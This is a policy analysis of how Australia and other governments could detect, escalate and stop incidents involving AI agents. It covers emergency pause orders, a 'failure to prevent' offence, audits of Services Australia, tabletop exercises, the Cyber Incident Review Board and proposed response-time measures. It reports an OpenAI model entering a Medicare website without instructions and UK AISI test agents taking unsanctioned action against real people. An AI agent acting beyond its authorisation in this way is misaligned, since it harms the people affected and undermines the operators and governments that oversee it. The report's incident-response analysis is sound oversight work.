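None of these requires a developer to pause a model when the government asks. A regulator might fine a developer months later for poor security controls, but that would not help an official who needs an agent stopped tonight. The legislation could allow emergency orders that expire after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends them. The time limit would matter because officials will sometimes be wrong, and stopping a model that hospitals rely on could do more harm than the incident.

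EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not specified the size of the penalties and planned more consultation. OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law, according to So.

The standards would apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia or want to. They would probably cover OpenAI, which has many Australian customers. They might not cover a developer with no business in Australia, even though its agents could reach Australian websites just as easily.

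The government also wants these companies to invest. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the difficulty of punishing poor safety standards without discouraging investment. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain, which would mean attracting the computers that train models. PM&C's review also described local training as a source of leverage.

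This argument is partly right, because officials can send an order, or the police, to a data centre in Sydney but not to one in Texas. But a company that has promised billions of dollars of investment also has leverage, because it can threaten to cancel it. Parliament's joint select committee on AI has recommended conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Those conditions would be easier to set before the companies build anything.

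### Recommendation 8 and the criminal law

The official review recommends that the Attorney-General's Department consider options for reforming the criminal law (Recommendation 8). Bot Mutiny sets out two options, which the government could combine. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engaged in "harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

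The second option addresses a gap in the law. Australia's main computer offences generally require a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known what the model was doing in June. Home Affairs minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

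Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty when an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribes. Courts can judge those procedures against years of practice in other companies. It is much harder to know which steps are reasonable for an AI agent, because the standards are new and the models change every few months.

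The offence might not have covered the Medicare case either. A prosecutor could point out that the model lacked the usual safeguards and that OpenAI did not notice the entry for weeks. But OpenAI could reply that reading aggregate statistics is not "harmful conduct". The government would need to define that phrase broadly enough to cover the incident that prompted the law without criminalising minor faults.

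### Can one body enforce rules and hear candid reports?

Suppose a duty officer asks a developer whether its staff had switched off an agent's monitoring. An honest yes might help stop the agent within the hour, but it might also be the best evidence against the company in a failure-to-prevent case. If the officer works for the regulator, the developer's lawyers will probably want to approve the answer first.

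Still, there is a good case for combining the roles. A regulator can insist on an answer, and it can compare what a company says during an incident with the company's published safety framework. Australia's privacy regulator takes companies to court over data breaches, and companies still send it hundreds of compulsory breach notices a year.

That example shows that companies will send a required notice to an enforcer, but it is weaker evidence that they will speak freely to one. A notice can be accurate and still leave out anything the company's lawyers would worry about disclosing. During an emergency, officials need guesses and tentative explanations as well as confirmed facts.

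Australia has generally separated these roles for cyber incidents. Its Coordinator cannot enforce rules, and its Cyber Incident Review Board is independent. A section of the Cyber Security Act covers whether courts can admit what companies tell the board as evidence (Federal Register of Legislation). PM&C calls close cooperation with industry the foundation of Australia's approach to cyber security, but also wants "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

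The government could keep both by giving the regulator the formal notice and leaving the emergency conversation to the Coordinator. The regulator could ask its own questions once the incident was under control. Staff should not move between the two teams during a case, and the Coordinator should tell the developer at the start which of its answers the regulator could see. One difficulty is that, according to Information Age, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, so its staff might be helping in the emergency while testing the company's models for the regulator.

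### When the developer is abroad

Australia can write laws that apply to foreign companies, but it cannot send police to search their offices abroad. Its agreement with the United States on electronic data, in force since January 2024, lets Australian investigators send some orders directly to American companies. But the agreement is for investigating serious crime and does not let Australia target American people or companies, so it would probably not help with a developer's own logs. Investigators would have to ask the US Justice Department for legal help, which often takes months.

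In the first hours, officials would have to rely on other routes:

| Route | What it can do | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company liaison staff | Reach the engineers running the model, perhaps within minutes | Local staff may have no authority to stop it |
| Allied cyber agencies | ASD can share evidence with the NSA and CISA at any hour | They may not be able to compel the developer either |
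| AI safety institutes | Ask a foreign institute that has tested the model whether the behaviour is familiar | Their international network is for research, not emergencies |
| Diplomats and leaders | Press the company or its government | Slower, and the request may become a political dispute |

Liaison staff should usually get the first call. This requires the developer to give the government the name of someone who can stop a model and a number that person answers at night. The staff exchanges that PM&C recommends could help officials find the right person. ASD should call its American counterparts at the same time, because they may know whether the same agent is inside other systems.

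Grundy and Sadler want the crisis channels in the defence and foreign affairs departments to cover AI incidents. Diplomats would be most useful if the company refused to help, since the US government has far more ways to pressure an American company than Australia does.

Agencies can also block an agent's traffic, change passwords and take exposed websites offline without permission from anyone overseas. These measures protect only the systems that officials know about, and an agent can often come back from a different address.

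The government could also put pressure on the developer through its customers. Cyber Daily reports that the government is considering a "vendor-risk direction power" for cases in which a company or its products pose a material risk to national security. This could let officials tell every bank and hospital to stop using a particular model. Gilbert + Tobin's *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* describes the power as a way to coordinate such action, and also describes a separate proposal for tailored, time-limited conditions such as access controls. Many developers would worry more about losing a whole country's banks as customers than about a fine. But suddenly removing a model could disrupt the services that depend on it, so officials should use the power in an emergency only if leaving the model in place is clearly worse.

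The government is also seeking views on raising the maximum penalty for defying some ministerial directions under the critical infrastructure law to 2,000 penalty units. For a company, that would be more than A$3 million, which is less than OpenAI was spending each week on its search for other incidents.

### The US–China channel and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, but they have published little about how it would work. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the US had announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI after a summit that month. It is unclear which incidents would lead to a call, who would answer it or how much they would have to reveal.

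The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

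Even a vague channel could be useful if an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network. China might assume that the US government had sent it, and a quick call could make retaliation less likely. The channel would be less useful to Australia, which is not part of it and would depend on the US to pass on a warning.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include more countries. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Australia, China and the United States. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. So far, no other government has publicly agreed to its terms.

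*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Other countries might sign up to the principles more readily because Britain would not be asking them to copy its own law. But the G20 works by consensus, so the part on disclosing incidents may end up vague. Even a modest agreement could help if each country named one office that can be reached at any hour and promised to pass urgent warnings to the developer the same day.

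## How well do these arrangements work when tested?

The early steps of a response have been tested much less than the later ones. Most published exercises begin once ministers know there is a crisis, but in the Medicare case the warning stalled several steps before reaching ministers. Auditors had examined those early steps at Services Australia two years earlier and found that the agency had no time limits for them.

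### The 2024 audit of Services Australia

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO, 2024) examined how Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, managed cyber incidents. The auditors read plans, met security staff, walked through procedures and tested a sample of past responses. They rated both agencies "partly effective" and thought neither was well placed to keep its services running after a significant incident.

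For Services Australia, the auditors compared what they found with government security rules and ASD's guidelines:

| Area | Requirements met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and procedures | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Investigation and response | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Recovery | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Several of the gaps that ANAO described are relevant to what happened in September 2026:

- The agency had no time limits for triage and escalation, or for reporting incidents to ASD and other affected bodies.
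- Its incident plan did not name a monitored email address for all security matters, which the government's rules require.
- It had removed cyber incidents from its general escalation policy in June 2023 and had no other policy for managing them.
- It had no documented plan to test its procedures.

An audit like this checks plans and records, but an agency with poor paperwork can still work quickly. In a sample from July and August 2023, Services Australia staff triaged 95% of security alerts within 12 hours and high-priority ones within an hour. But those alerts came from software that monitors the agency's own logs and keeps unassigned alerts on a dashboard, whereas OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for 35.5 hours. The agency was probably much better at handling alarms from its own systems than warnings from outsiders, which would include most reports from developers.

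The auditors also had no major incident to study, because Services Australia had none to report between July 2022 and October 2023. The closest case was a breach at a law firm, HWL Ebsworth, that affected the agency indirectly. The National Cyber Security Coordinator notified Services Australia of the breach, so the case did not test whether the agency would call the Coordinator.

The audit also gives a reason to distrust self-assessment. Services Australia graded itself "Full" for security reporting for 2022–23, a grade that means meeting every external reporting obligation on time. The auditors found that the agency had not defined "on time" for significant incidents.

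### Had the agency fixed these problems by September 2026?

Services Australia agreed to all ten of the recommendations addressed to it. Two of them might have helped a lot in the Medicare case, one to set time limits for triage and escalation and one to set them for reporting inside and outside the agency. It is unclear whether the agency had done either by September 2026. Staff were checking the inbox daily by then, so someone had assigned that job. But they took until the fifth day to confirm a serious flaw, which suggests that either no time limit covered emailed reports or staff missed it.

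Services Australia's record on other recommendations is mixed. It seems to act on them, but sometimes only after years. A later privacy audit by the Australian National Audit Office found that the agency missed the legal 30-day limit for assessing possible data breaches in 2022–23 and 2023–24, then met it in 2024–25. Of 13 recommendations from the privacy regulator, it had carried out nine in full and two in part, and the other two were no longer relevant. But given the growing risk, it was too slow in fixing problems that earlier audits had found with staff access to its systems.

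When planning its 2026–27 audits, ANAO still listed cyber security among the agency's primary risks. Auditors could settle the question in a follow-up audit by asking when each time limit took effect.

### CISA's exercises and playbook

The US cyber agency CISA ran its first tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary incident without touching real systems. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour session at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 experts from government and industry worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. They looked for ways to share information and for weaknesses in their response plans.

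OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the simulation, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it was.

In the 2024 exercise, officials mainly practised protecting AI systems. CISA's definition of an incident for the exercise covered threats to an AI system, to other systems that the AI system enabled or created, and to information on any of them. It would not clearly have covered the Medicare case, in which an AI system broke into an ordinary website.

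A second exercise followed, and CISA planned to use the lessons from both in a playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook, published in January 2025, gives companies checklists of what to tell CISA and describes what CISA does with the information. This guidance probably made reports more useful, but the playbook is voluntary and did not change which agency leads.

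### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the three sessions, which the research organisation RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

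The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on its developer's account. National agencies did not know how exposed critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

In the second half, a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards appeared. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it on their own computers. The government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer. Any plan that depends on asking a company to stop its model will have the same problem, so officials also need to practise protecting likely targets.

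These were discussions among at most 60 people, and Shamir and colleagues did not time anyone's decisions. Still, the trouble with thresholds resembles what PM&C found in a real case, where officials were unsure how novel the incident was. The problem is therefore less likely to be limited to Australia.

The European officials started the exercise in the role of ministers already facing a crisis. RAND takes a similar approach in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's principals (the heads of the main security departments). Neither design tests whether a junior analyst would recognise the first warning and call the right person.

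Other work comes less close to testing the response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation the think tank held alongside a symposium in Washington in April 2025. In July 2026 the British government's science office published five AI scenarios. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that they were for developing policy.

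AI companies have been rehearsing too. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that companies were preparing for the public reaction to a major incident. This is sensible, but it does not show whether a duty officer in Canberra could reach an engineer in San Francisco at night.

No published exercise appears to have brought together a frontier developer, an AI safety institute and a national coordinator to respond to an AI agent acting without instructions. Britain may be the first to try, once it finishes its plan for incidents involving AI agents. The culture department is helping to develop that plan, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

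Australia could run a useful exercise without waiting for a new plan. The exercise could start with a vague email from a developer on a Friday afternoon and leave the participants to work out who else should know. The developer's own staff should play the developer, because officials would tend to make the company too easy to reach.

Even then, people in an exercise know something is about to go wrong, so they read an ordinary email much more carefully than they would at work. Unannounced drills would partly solve this. An official could send a realistic report to an agency's public inbox and time how long it takes to reach the Coordinator. One person in each agency would need to know about the drill so nobody shut down a real service.

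### When the AI safety institute is the operator

A real incident shows how people respond outside a test, but it covers only one path through the arrangements, once. Britain had one in July 2026, inside its AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of models' hacking abilities. AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

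The institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do if misused. Its monitoring worked better than OpenAI's in June. But the agents had already been active for some time when the institute understood what they were doing, so the alarm probably came later than it should have.

Asking an AI safety institute to advise on every control incident is also a problem when the institute is the operator, as it was in this case, because its staff would be judging their own precautions. In such a case, the national cyber agency should lead the questioning, with help from outside model specialists, perhaps from an allied country's institute. Australia's institute should agree on a substitute adviser before it runs similar tests.

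### The Cyber Incident Review Board

Australia set up the Cyber Incident Review Board in 2026 to learn from serious incidents after they are over. In *Cyber Incident Review Board Established*, Burke describes the board's reviews as "no-fault". Because the board leaves blame to others, people may be franker with it than with a regulator.

Narelle Devine, the global chief information security officer at the telecoms company Telstra, chairs the board. The other six members are four corporate security executives, a cyber security professor and a lawyer. They know how large organisations handle intrusions, so they are well suited to examine why an email took nine days to reach the Coordinator. None of them comes from an AI developer or an AI safety institute, so the board would need outside help to explain a model's behaviour.

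The board reviews "significant cyber security incidents". The Medicare case was probably a cyber security incident, but it is less clear that it was significant. If the members considered only the damage, they could reasonably decline to review it. But the case fits well under another ground in the Cyber Security Act 2024, which covers incidents involving novel or complex methods or technologies, where understanding them would improve the country's preparedness.

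Other AI incidents would be harder to bring within the board's remit. A model leaving drug allergies out of patient summaries might qualify if officials treated the omissions as damage to the integrity of data. A model helping someone grow a virus almost certainly would not, and neither would a false tip to the police. Parliament could extend the board's remit to serious AI incidents of any kind.

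There is no public sign that the board has taken up the Medicare case. The board could examine the government's nine days using Australian records alone, without OpenAI's cooperation.

### Measures a government could publish

A government could show whether its response is improving by publishing a few times each year. The emails and messages that Information Age arranged into a timeline, together with OpenAI's account, give a starting point for each:

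| Measure | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Developer's own record of the event to its first report | At least 29 days |
| Report's arrival to someone reading it | 35.5 hours |
| Report's arrival to the Coordinator hearing | About 216 hours |
| Report's arrival to the AI Safety Institute hearing | About 216 hours |
| Report's arrival to the first request to the developer for details | 12 days |

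The third is the most useful, because most decisions about who should respond depend on that call. The clock should start when a report arrives, not when somebody opens it. Otherwise an email could sit unread for a week without affecting the figures.

Agencies should publish the slowest time as well as the median, because even one lost warning could be important. Sample checks of reports that never reached the Coordinator would also help, because an agency could otherwise get excellent figures by passing on only the obvious cases.

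Counts of completed work are easier to collect but give the public less information about the response. Britain, for example, has used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to Narayan. This work is valuable and may well prevent some incidents, but it is not evidence of how quickly a department would call for help.

Keeping the necessary records may take some effort. When the Australian National Audit Office asked Services Australia for its archived security alerts from June 2022 to October 2023, the agency could not provide them all. Someone outside the responding agencies should also check the figures, given how Services Australia assessed its own reporting.

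There may be few real AI incidents, so some of the data would have to come from drills. But a short run of successful drills can be misleading. If an agency passes all of 20 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The government would need about 60 passes in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 5%.

Publishing each agency's response times could help attackers, for instance by revealing that an agency is slow at weekends. Publishing only annual figures for the whole government would reduce that risk, and ministers could receive each agency's results privately. The audit office should see those results too, because the public could not tell from the combined figures which agency was slow.
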